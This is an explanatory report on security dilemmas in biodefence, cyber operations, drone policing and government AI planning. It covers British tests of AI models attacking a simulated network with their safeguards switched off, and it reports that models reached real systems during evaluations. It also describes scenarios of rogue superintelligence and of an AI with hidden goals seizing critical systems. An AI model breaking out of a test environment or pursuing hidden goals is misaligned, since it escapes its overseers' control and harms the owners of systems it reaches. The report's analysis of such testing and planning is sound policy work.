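Some American biodefence money was well spent even though nobody attacked with smallpox. It helped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, which doctors used in 2022 against mpox, a related disease.

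### The dispute over American biodefence laboratories

Laboratories that make or modify dangerous germs to see what they can do give a rival more reason to worry than a vaccine order does. A week before the September 11 attacks, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects of roughly this kind. The CIA had built a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. One Pentagon agency had set up a small germ plant with commercially available equipment, though it produced only harmless microbes. Another Pentagon agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to learn whether the American vaccine still worked.

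Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whether such work is legal depends mainly on its purpose. The convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, so the same freezer of anthrax can be lawful in a vaccine laboratory but unlawful in a weapons plant. Applying the treaty therefore raises Jervis's problem of telling offence from defence. The convention also has no inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, partly because it feared they would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies.

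The dispute grew after the Department of Homeland Security planned a new centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the home of the Army's biodefence laboratory, to study how dangerous particular germs could be. Critics, including James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, argued that Washington would probably call the same work a violation if it found a rival doing it in secret. Jonathan Tucker, an arms control specialist, warned in 2006 of a biological security dilemma. He feared that other countries would suspect a hidden weapons programme and start similar research as a hedge, and that the research would produce dangerous knowledge that could leak.

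Officials replied that the work was defensive and legal, and that government lawyers and scientists reviewed it for compliance. James Petro and Seth Carus, who worked on the subject inside the US defence establishment, made a fuller case in 2005. They argued that intelligence on foreign germ programmes is poor, so the government needs laboratory evidence to decide which threats are real and which vaccines to buy. This is reasonable, since a wrong guess about a germ could waste years of vaccine development, and some experiments could reduce threat inflation by showing that a feared threat does not work. But the argument addresses American intentions, while Tucker worried about what foreigners would believe, and an internal review they cannot see does little to reassure them.

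The anthrax letters gave the critics a different argument. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He had died before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from a programme to defend against it, and no foreign rival was involved in the attack that became the main reason to expand such programmes.

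### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan, an American scholar who later advised the Biden White House on AI, argues that in hacking, defenders may study a rival from inside the rival's own computers. According to the Belfer Center's overview, the book draws on case studies of past operations and on documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks.

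A review in Lawfare sets out his reasoning in three steps:

1. A government that wants to be able to damage a rival's network has to break in well in advance. Buchanan's own summary for the Council on Foreign Relations stresses how much preparation a significant, targeted attack needs.
2. A government that wants only to defend itself also has reason to break in, because it can then learn what the rival's hackers are planning and which tools they use.
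3. Governments therefore break in whenever they can, but treat intrusions into their own networks as threatening.

Suppose Southland's engineers find Northland's software hidden in a power company's network. Northland may have put it there to watch Southland's hackers, who once used that network as a staging post. The engineers can't tell why it is there, only that a foreign government controls software in a place where it could cut off electricity. Buchanan argues that governments often launch these intrusions with "genuinely defensive intent", but that the other side is unlikely to see them that way. In an ISSF roundtable on Buchanan's book, one scholar adds that software used for spying can easily be used for attack.

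Defense One (2017) applied the argument to hidden software that the United States had reportedly prepared to place in Russian networks after Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Washington could regard the software as a deterrent, but Moscow would have to consider that a later U.S. president might use it first. Russia might then take "defensive" measures that threatened the United States.

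Buchanan's argument explains why two frightened governments would hack each other, but it does not show that fear is the usual motive. Governments also break into networks to steal designs and read diplomats' mail, and would do so even if they felt safe. They have also tolerated a great deal of spying from each other without a crisis. During the Biden administration, Chinese hackers got into American communications networks, water systems and power grids in campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. American officials treat these as preparation for attack or as espionage, and it is hard to find a defensive reason for access to a water system. Buchanan's argument still applies to the response, since American operations to counter the campaigns could look just as hostile to Beijing.

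### Testing whether AI can hack

AI changes the problem because a government can now study an attacker by running one. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published the results of letting OpenAI's models attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest test network so far, with stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in.

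| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost in model usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | Failed every attempt | – | – |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last "a lot longer". In April, a model had become the first to complete the institute's earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

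For this test, the institute switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22 percent, and that estimate applies only to this network. Even so, the difference between the older model and the newer ones is too large to be due to luck.

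OpenAI had already built the models and would have had them without the institute's test, so the institute did not create the hacking ability it measured. After the test, the institute had a score, a report and a practice network. These are much less alarming than a new strain of anthrax, but a government can use a practice network to measure a danger, train defenders or rehearse an attack.

The NSA's work with Mythos is closer to building a capability. Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, took this to mean that the work involved offensive operations, but Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that nobody had confirmed offensive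 use.

A *New York Times* article from August, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), cited officials who said the NSA was using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described tests of whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. The sources were anonymous, and the article does not report that the NSA had used Mythos to break into one.

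The Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop two restrictions on their military use, but the NSA kept Mythos anyway. Senior agency officials argued that without it, finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder. A senior official who had recently left the government said that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament". The same software serves both repairs and competition with rivals. Northland's hospital program was in almost exactly the same position, except that its rivals had to imagine the offensive use, which America's rivals could read about in a newspaper.

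### Secrecy, cost, copying and sharing

| Study | Secrecy | Main cost | Ease of copying | Value to other defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | Low | A two-day meeting | Easy, but there is no weapon to copy | High |
| US biodefence laboratories | High for work on new dangers | Specialised buildings and staff | Hard for outsiders, easier for staff | Vaccines help everyone; details of a dangerous germ may help attackers |
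| UK test of OpenAI's models | Low | Five months of work, then cheap runs | Depends on access to a similar model | Moderate: a warning and general advice |
| NSA work with Mythos | High | Undisclosed | Depends on access to a similar model | High for flaws it reports, none for flaws it keeps |

A rival's suspicions depend most on secrecy. The British institute published its results within three weeks of testing GPT-6.2 Astra, along with the conditions that made them less alarming. Both China and British hospitals can read them. But the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design of the test network, and it is part of GCHQ, which also spies on foreign communications. A suspicious reader in Beijing could assume that GCHQ learned more than the institute published.

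AI differs from biology most in cost and ease of copying. A laboratory that can safely handle dangerous germs takes years to build. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An attacker would still need a model of similar ability without its safeguards, but that barrier may not last. In its earlier research, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the leading models in hacking ability by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this finding may not hold for the larger jumps in ability that came later.

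Attackers are already copying tools built to test defences, which increases the threat even when no rival government feels afraid. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC, which says that since September organisations in several sectors have reported attacks by criminals and others using AI frameworks "originally designed for red teaming", meaning authorised practice attacks. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability.

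Testing can also go wrong by accident. To learn what models can do, testers try to reproduce the conditions a capable human attacker would have, which the AI Security Institute says can include internet access. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means. These incidents resemble a laboratory leak, though a computer intrusion does not spread by itself the way smallpox does.

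The best argument for doing the tests is that the results can be shared with defenders. On the day the British results appeared, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risks had changed for all of them. The AI Security Institute also spent two weeks using leading models to look for mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, and fixed several real ones. Canada's cyber agency takes part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to secure software, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) presents that work as a way to help defenders keep up. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November, developers had repaired more than a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel in a single month.

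A repair to widely used software protects Chinese users as well as American ones, but an agency may want to exploit a flaw it finds. If the NSA tells the software's maker, it loses a way into foreign networks, and if it keeps quiet, American users stay exposed too. The US government has a formal process for making this choice, but rivals cannot check the results, because the repairs they can count don't show how many flaws the agency has kept.

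### Did any rival respond to the testing?

There is no good public evidence that a rival built anything because of the tests described here. In biology, the best testimony about a rival's fears comes from Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet germ weapons programme who later defected. The United States gave up germ weapons in 1969, but Alibek said that his superiors told staff the Americans were still making them in secret, and that he stopped believing it only after visiting American sites in 1991. His account supports the critics' claim that rivals will assume the worst about closed laboratories. It is weak evidence that American *defensive* research caused the Soviet programme. Soviet leaders greatly expanded that programme in the 1970s, and it gave them a weapon they thought worth having.

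Russia has since accused the United States of running germ weapons laboratories in neighbouring countries, and in 2022 it asked the UN Security Council to investigate its claims about laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the proposal. Russia had invaded Ukraine that year and needed to justify the invasion, so the accusations are weak evidence of what Russian planners privately believed.

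The clearest sign of a rival's alarm about AI hacking is an article that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in September 2026. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking and wrote that such abilities posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. His article looks like the fourth of the five steps, in which a rival sees a capability as a threat. But Chen was worried about what the models could do, and he would have had the same reason to worry if no government had tested them.

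The response Chen called for was also defensive. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up quickly. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen also called AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers and a strategic industry. He presented AI's status as a strategic industry as established Party policy, though, and China's national plan for spreading AI through its economy dates from 2025, before Mythos. Some Chinese officials have privately raised the idea of arms control for AI, according to the August article on the NSA. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, thinks they see a gap that favours the United States. Fear of a rival's capability can lead a government to seek limits on that capability as well as to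 build its own.

China may be building the capability in secret, and Chen did not discuss China's own hacking. Technical papers that leaked earlier in 2026 appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure, and perhaps for training AI to support such attacks. Work on the platform probably began before the NSA started using Mythos, and its targets were China's neighbours, so it is hard to explain as a response to American or British tests.

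## What have police forecasts of AI and robot crime led to?

European governments are spending hundreds of millions of euros on drones and drone defences, but they had begun or announced much of this work before Europol published its best-known forecast of robot crime. Drone incidents and the war in Ukraine explain the spending better than the forecast does. A police forecast is also less likely to start the kind of race that the five steps describe, because criminals do not respond to police preparations as a rival state responds to an army's.

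### Europol's scenarios for 2035

In 2019, EU ministers had Europol set up an Innovation Lab to find and develop technology for police forces, according to Europol's *Assessing technology in law enforcement* (2025). Europol also published an early report that year on how AI, quantum computing and other technologies might change crime, partly to build its own skill at foresight (Riehle, *Europol Report on Disruptive Technologies and Future Crime*, 2019).

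The lab's *The Unmanned Future(s)*, published on 8 December 2025, combines evidence about how criminals and police already use drones and robots with fictional scenes set in 2035. Riehle (2026) summarises the evidence in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems on Law Enforcement*. Europol treats 2022 as a turning point, when organised crime began using unmanned machines in the air, on the ground and under water. Some drone pilots now advertise their services online, so a gang can hire one and stay away from the crime scene, which Europol calls "crime-at-a-distance".

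The scenes imagined for 2035 go much further. In Hart's *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* (2025), hackers take over care robots to spy on families or groom children. Gangs fight over territory with drones and homemade explosives, and terrorists attack cities with swarms of drones, some perhaps scavenged from Ukraine. People riot and smash robots because they are angry about losing their jobs to machines. Police carry "RoboFreezer guns" and worry that a robot in custody will escape or record what it sees.

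A Europol spokesperson told *The Telegraph* that the agency "can't predict the future" and had tried to "anticipate plausible future scenarios". That is a reasonable description of a foresight exercise, though readers may take "plausible" to mean fairly likely.

The nine recommendations listed in Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats for law enforcement* are much more modest. Europol asks police forces to agree on a strategy, train their staff, consult the public, share forensic data on criminals' drones, and connect unmanned systems to their existing databases. It also wants EU standards, joint purchasing, a shared centre of expertise, and a place where forces can test equipment together in realistic conditions. Police could justify nearly all of this by pointing to the drones that criminals already fly.

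Some of Europol's advice should reduce threat inflation. It notes that reports of mysterious objects in the sky can attract heavy press coverage and use a lot of resources, even when the objects turn out to be ordinary aircraft. It tells police to check radar and aircraft-tracking data first, and to keep reports of large long-range drones separate from those of small ones.

### "We must match"

Some press coverage was more alarming than the recommendations. In *EU police warn of looming 'Robocop-style dystopia'*, Stevens (2025) wrote for GB News that the report "predicts" attacks by extremists with pocket-sized AI drones. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, called the scenes "predicted scenarios".

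The Irish Examiner's *'We must match drone and robot tech that criminals and terrorists are using' – Europol* presents the demand in its title as a quotation from the agency, but no such quotation appears in the article. The closest statement is in *Europol Warns*, where van der Hoeven paraphrases Europol's conclusion that police must adapt at least as quickly as criminals. Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, said that criminals already use unmanned systems and that "we have to ask ourselves" how they might use them some years from now.

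The difference matters because a police force trying to match criminals' technology would mainly buy drones and robots, while one following the recommendations would put much of its effort into training, rules and evidence. Europol does want police to have better machines, so the headline exaggerates a real theme. Other outlets were more restrained. *Drones and robots in crime fighting*, from heise online, led with the limits Europol had admitted, such as the machines' low autonomy and police reliance on a few suppliers. None of this coverage shows that a minister took the scenes for predictions.

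### Objections from roboticists

Martim Brandão, who lectures in robotics at King's College London, told Hart that criminals could plausibly use hacked home robots for spying and blackmail, because similar incidents have already happened. He was less confident about terrorist attacks with scavenged drones or violent reactions to automation, and knew of no evidence for them. Giovanni Luca Masala of the University of Kent pointed out that the spread of robots also depends on cost, demand and mass production. Denis Niezgoda, an executive at the robot maker Locus Robotics, cited real technical and regulatory barriers and did not believe that robots would "erase work", though his company has a commercial reason to say so.

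There is more evidence for drone terrorism than Brandão's remark suggests. Islamic State fitted consumer drones with devices for dropping grenades and mortar shells, as Paterson and Khalil (2026) describe in *The ungoverned sky*. The European Commission's *On countering potential threats posed by drones* (2023) reports that a Spanish court had sentenced a man for planning to attack a football stadium with an explosive drone, and that a Belgian had been sentenced for attempting to bomb a prison with drones. These cases make a small attack credible, but they are much weaker evidence for swarms over European cities.

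Masala still supported Europol's recommendations. "One way or another, criminals will use any kind of new technology", he said, so police who barely know how to use a drone can't compete. This is a good argument for training and for buying equipment that meets a present need, but a weak one for preparing for every scenario in the report. Criminals adopt tools that are cheap and useful to them, and nobody knows whether care robots will be either.

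Brandão also objected that Europol had worried about criminals exploiting robots but ignored the possibility that police would do the same. He said he feared police and intelligence agencies exploiting robots' weaknesses more than he feared terrorists doing so. The Commission's 2023 policy gives him some support, as it calls for "sophisticated cyber solutions" that would let police take control of a suspect's drone and land it intact, for use as evidence. Such a tool may rely on a flaw in the drone's software or radio link, and police who have one have a reason to want the flaw left unfixed. The NSA faces the same conflict over the software flaws it finds. Europol's recommendation to consult the public does not resolve this conflict, because police would have to keep such flaws secret for the tools to keep working.

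### What came first

The Commission and EU governments held their first counter-drone workshop in 2016 and began testing equipment in 2019. The 2023 policy set out an expert group, a common method for testing equipment, more training, a possible database of drone incidents, and a laboratory that would grow into a "counter-drone centre of excellence". At least five of Europol's nine recommendations resemble something in that policy. The Commission had already complained about relying on non-European suppliers.

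Drone-related disruptions at European airports quadrupled between January 2024 and November 2025, according to a Euronews count cited by the Irish Examiner. In early October 2025, while Munich Airport dealt with its second closure in 24 hours over suspected drones, the EU's migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, said €250 million from a border fund would go to drones.

| Date | Event | Relation to Europol's report |
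|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The Commission sets out its counter-drone policy | Two years earlier |
| October 2025 | Brunner announces €250 million for drones | Two months earlier |
| 8 December 2025 | EU home affairs ministers discuss criminal and hostile drones | Same day |
| February 2026 | The Commission publishes an action plan on drone security | Two months later; the Commission says it builds on the 2023 policy |
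| By October 2026 | The Commission adds €169 million, then €130 million | Later; the Commission links the €130 million to the action plan |

Parts of Europol's report leaked during the autumn, so its publication date is an imperfect guide to whether it influenced a policy, but the leak came too late to affect a policy from 2023. The Danish government, which then chaired the Council, gave the ministers a paper for their December meeting. Wahl (2025), in *JHA Council Discusses Internal Security Implications of Drones*, says that the paper described several recent incidents and listed existing EU measures.

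The European Commission describes its *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) as a replacement for a planned review of the 2023 policy and a response to calls from member states and the European Parliament. Europol's report may have strengthened the case for the plan or influenced some details, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause. As with Dark Winter, real incidents seem to have led to more funding than imagined ones.

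Europol stood to gain from a forecast that called for more coordination, because the Commission was preparing to revise the agency's powers. *Upgrading Europol* (2026) traces that reform to a work programme of October 2025. In Pantrey's notes on the February press conference, *EC Press Conference* (2026), a Commission speaker says that drones will play an important role in the review. This gave Europol a motive to exaggerate, but it isn't evidence that Europol did so.

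The border funds now total €549 million, based on figures in The Brussels Times' *EU boosts counter-drone efforts with €130m funding injection* (2026). That is a little over 1 percent of what the Pentagon requested for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in a single year, and it pays for ordinary surveillance drones as well as defences. The funding also does not guarantee equipment, as a leaked report found that only a third of EU counter-drone programmes would deliver by 2030, according to Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026).

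### How gangs differ from governments

A government that arms against a neighbour risks frightening it into arming too. Police seldom have this problem with a smuggling gang. They want the gang to be afraid, and it would not smuggle less if they held back. Gangs will not agree to limit their drones or let inspectors count them, and few are likely to read foresight reports.

Unlike generals, police can ask legislators to regulate the companies that supply both them and their adversaries. Europol complains, for example, that the EU has no common requirement for drones to stay out of restricted areas. Such a rule would stop careless hobbyists and some criminals, but it would do less to stop gangs that build their own drones. Europol says some gangs can now do this to a professional standard.

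Most gangs want profit, so they stop using a method when it no longer pays. Suppose a gang earns €5,000 if a load of drugs reaches a prison yard and loses €1,000 in drone and cargo if guards stop it. If *p* is the chance of getting through, a flight is worth making when 5,000*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 1/6. Jammers that stop 90 percent of flights would end the trade. But if another €500 buys a drone that resists jamming and gets through 60 percent of the time, the gang will earn an average of €2,400 a flight and will pay for the upgrade.

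This is still action and reaction, but it has a limit that a contest between states may lack. The gang will never spend more on beating the jammers than the drugs are worth, whereas a government that fears for its survival may keep building at almost any cost. Gangs can also fear each other. They cannot ask the police for protection, so two rival gangs are in much the same position as Herz's groups with no authority above them. If one gang has armed drones, the other has a reason to get some.

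The argument that criminals adapt to police countermeasures is stronger than the evidence for it. In its 2023 policy, the Commission says that criminals use "counter-counter-drone systems", which interfere with the equipment meant to stop their drones, but it gives no example. Europol found in 2026 that criminal networks keep adapting and regenerating under police pressure, according to HSToday's *How the EU's Most Threatening Criminal Networks Exploit Society, Europol Report Reveals*, but that finding covers organised crime in general. Europol also points out that jamming may not work on a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so a gang could respond to jamming by using one, but this is not evidence that any gang has.

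Other figures show criminals adopting technology but don't establish that they are adapting to defences. Chatham House's *A 'Drone Wall' is needed for Europe to defend against a new threat* (2025) reports that incidents of drones smuggling goods into British prisons rose by 43 percent in a year. Smugglers could have found a way around the prisons' defences, or drones may just have become cheaper and easier to fly. Help Net Security's *How AI, corruption and digital tools fuel Europe's criminal underworld* cites Europol's finding that AI increasingly drives online fraud, but fraudsters would want convincing fake messages whether or not banks had improved their filters. To show adaptation, a researcher would need to compare prisons that installed jammers with similar ones that did not, and see whether smugglers changed their drones or moved to the unprotected prisons.

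### Does police demand spill over into competition between states?

Police spending could still contribute to a race between governments if it pays for technology that armies also use. EU officials want some of this overlap. The 2023 policy calls for closer links between the civil security, defence and space industries, so that each can use the others' inventions, and it mentions €43 million from the European Defence Fund for a mobile system against drones, including swarms. The Danish paper pointed to plans for the next EU budget to fund "civilian, dual-use and defence" drones and counter-drone systems. Companies also show their products directly to police, and AI-based analytics and unmanned systems were among the main subjects at Europol's industry days in February 2025, according to ENACT (2026), an EU-funded project.

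The wish for European suppliers could also contribute to a capability race. Europol says that police depend on a small number of companies in the United States and Asia, and it worries about both security and supply. If European governments used police contracts to build up their own drone industry, their armies would benefit too. Foreign governments might object, though perhaps more because of lost sales than out of fear.

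The spillover is limited, partly because armies can destroy a hostile drone, while police usually want it intact to find out who sent it and must protect people underneath. Much of what police buy, such as net guns and short-range jammers, would also look defensive to a rival by Jervis's tests. Long-range surveillance drones and tools for taking over other people's machines are more ambiguous.

There is very little evidence that European police demand has changed any rival's programme. The documents show shared funding and a desire for shared technology, but not that Russia or China noticed the police purchases and built something in response. There is also no good evidence that exports of police equipment have had this effect.

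Crime and state rivalry are also hard to tell apart. Chatham House attributes some of the 2025 drone incursions to "capable actors" and sees them as an extension of earlier harassment meant to show what those actors could do. If a hostile government sent the drones, equipment bought to protect airports is partly a response to that government, even though Europol wrote about gangs.

So far, there is clearer evidence of technology moving from war to crime than from policing to war. Futurism's *Crimes of the Future* quotes Europol as saying that advanced weapons have already "spilled over into organised crime and terrorism". Russian and Ukrainian forces began using fibre-optic drones to escape each other's jamming, and European police now have to plan for gangs that buy them.

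## What do government exercises on advanced AI recommend?

Published exercises on advanced AI mostly recommend international agreements and better defences, and seldom recommend racing. A workshop in Ottawa produced the only recommendation that governments prepare to sabotage a rival's AI. Several exercises make no recommendations. The exercises are more relevant to the danger of a race than Europol's scenarios are, because they deal with rival states as well as criminals.

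### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people spent a day in Ottawa discussing what AI might mean for national security by 2030. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which advises Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Two CIGI researchers, Cass-Beggs and da Mota, published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026).

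The scenarios are based on three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and how many developers are at the frontier (three). Of the 30 possible combinations, five were selected, with preference given to the more extreme ones because governments had neglected them.

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little more than in 2026, but people control it better | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and states |
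| Precarious Precipice | Beats people at many computer tasks, and may be one advance away from much more | Accidents, arms races and a slow loss of human influence |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | War between their owners |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Worldwide tyranny |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Human extinction |

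The main finding was that governments must start preparing for the whole range of scenarios, including the arrival of AGI or superintelligence within five years. The choice of scenarios made that finding likely, since three of the five feature superintelligence. The published account does not report how likely the participants thought any scenario was, before or after the discussion. Tetlock's experts overestimated how likely outcomes were after a similar exercise, but without those estimates nobody can tell whether the officials in Ottawa did too.

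Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plans. This is a good argument for making plans, which cost little, but a weaker one for adopting any particular programme, because a minister would also need to know how much the programme reduces the danger and whether it creates a new one.

Ottawa's Precarious Precipice scenario has AI agents in 2030 completing tasks that would take a human expert several hours or days. Part of this has already happened, so the scenario was, if anything, too cautious on this point. By February 2026, leading models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, succeeding about half the time, according to figures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science.

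### Arms control and sabotage on one list

The Ottawa recommendations are in tension with one another. Under them, the leading AI powers should negotiate arms control agreements, and nobody should build AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Governments should also spread reliable AI through the economy and remove regulations that slow its adoption. The arms control recommendation also includes considering "protocols for scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation".

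The stated purpose of those protocols is to prevent sudden escalation, which is less likely if each side knows roughly how the other will respond to a dangerous AI project. In a footnote, Cass-Beggs and da Mota refer to a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. But a government can't follow a sabotage protocol unless it is able to carry out the sabotage. It would need to have hacking tools built and probably break into the rival's data centres in advance, which recreates Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma.

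Some of the other tensions are easier to resolve. A hospital can use AI to read scans while governments forbid anyone to build a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also cite an argument by Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, published by RAND, that making AI more controllable encourages people to adopt it.

The report divides its proposals into 11 "no regrets" steps, which would help in most futures, and 23 "necessary bets", which suit particular ones. It says it may be necessary to carry out both kinds as soon as possible, whereas planners would normally prepare the bets and wait to see which future arrives. The bets include removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption and setting joint international limits on how far societies automate, and no government could do both at full strength. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the cost of acting now "relatively modest" compared with the stakes,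 but they do not estimate it, and they deliberately ignored whether their proposals were politically feasible.

Participants do not seem to have called for sabotage often. The report lists 45 recommendations from seven separate discussions, and none mentions it. Only one, on keeping skilled people to stay competitive, comes close to a call to race. Several would put pressure on another power, for example through sanctions or export controls, though participants warned that export controls could raise tensions if governments used them carelessly.

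In one discussion, participants imagined that China alone had a superintelligence. Some called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit. They worried less about an American superintelligence because the United States was an ally. When someone asked what would happen if that changed, some thought the practical course was to hope to be on America's good side. Despite its fear of China, the group recommended diplomacy, pressure from allied countries and efforts to detect early signs, rather than a Western effort to build superintelligence first.

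Ottawa participants who imagined an American monopoly on advanced AI saw nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap grew too wide. They thought rivals' beliefs about American AI would matter more than its actual capabilities. In considering how rivals might react, they improved on the American analysts in Garthoff's Cold War history, who almost never considered how their own country's forces looked from Moscow.

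It may have been easier for them because they were in Canada, which is unlikely to win a race to superintelligence and so has less reason to call for one. The host matters too. Cass-Beggs runs a CIGI programme to advance international governance of AI, so it is unsurprising that the workshop's report favours it. The think tank's earlier workshops with Canada's defence research agency, described in CIGI's *Artificial Intelligence for Defence and Security*, were about how AI could help with defence and security problems. A workshop on that subject would probably produce more proposals for using AI and fewer for limiting it.

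### Canadian and British exercises without a programme

Two other Canadian documents contain no recommendations. In May 2023 the Privy Council Office's intelligence analysts drew up a two-page inventory of AI risks after consulting academics, companies and Canada's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They judged it almost certain that states, extremists or criminals would use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. They did not know whether AI would help cyber attackers or defenders more. They also warned that competition was creating a race mentality that endangered human rights and democratic principles.

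In February 2026, Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* set out four scenarios, mostly about daily life. In one, people let AI agents choose their friends and partners. In another, institutions rush to use unreliable AI, and the people it harms cannot find anyone to hold responsible. The agency says it offers no specific policy guidance. Its staff had helped run two of the discussions in Ottawa, so the same government was studying both ordinary disruption and human extinction.

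The British government has published two sets of scenarios. Officials prepared the first, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), quickly in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. They consulted more than 70 experts for this work and a related risk paper. They started with 32 combinations of five uncertainties, discarded the incoherent ones, and had experts vote on the remaining 13 to choose the final five scenarios.

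The British officials deliberately left out any largely benign future and any action by the UK government. They had good reason to, because policies need to be tested against difficult conditions. But a minister who reads five troubled futures with no probabilities attached could easily conclude that trouble is the normal result. GO-Science also showed the scenarios to members of the public in a small, hurried study, and found that they could imagine the risks more easily than the opportunities. Sherman and colleagues found that imagining an illness made students think it more likely when the illness was easy to imagine.

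The 2023 set ends with three "low regret" areas for action: reducing bias in AI systems, teaching people to use AI safely, and working more closely with other countries. It describes the options on openness and the pace of development but doesn't recommend any of them.

GO-Science replaced these scenarios in June 2026. The new set includes a more hopeful future, called Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities better. GO-Science again gives no probabilities and says its findings are not policy prescriptions. The most extreme scenario, Take-Off, describes an American and Chinese arms race as tense as the Cold War, in which safety is a secondary priority and an AI system with hidden goals gains control of critical systems.

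GO-Science presents the race in its Take-Off scenario as a cause of disaster, but an official who thinks the race is coming anyway may still conclude that Britain should speed up. In the scenario, even a small lead might let one country use cyberwarfare to leave another "blind and defenceless", and Britain loses influence because it cannot compete.

### American planning for AGI

RAND has run crisis games in which players act as the president's senior security advisers. In one, a wave of cyberattacks hits the United States, and the players have to work out whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI acting by itself is responsible. Retaliating against China for something a rogue AI did might start a war. In late 2025, RAND published papers on possible routes to AGI and on ways to stop a rogue AI.

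The most important American planning body is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which a defence act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to set up by 1 April 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether the committee has met, so it may not yet exist in practice. DefenseScoop (2025) describes its task as preparing for systems more advanced than any that exist, up to and including AGI. An earlier Senate bill, on the U.S. Congress website, would have called it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The final law mentions AGI but, as Lawfare points out, does not define it.

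The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), gives the committee six duties. Three are to study where AI is heading, what adversaries may do with it, and how it would affect American commanders. Two concern policy and strategy for adopting advanced AI with proper oversight, including the money and staff this would require. The last is to analyse the threat from adversaries' AI and develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies to defend against such use".

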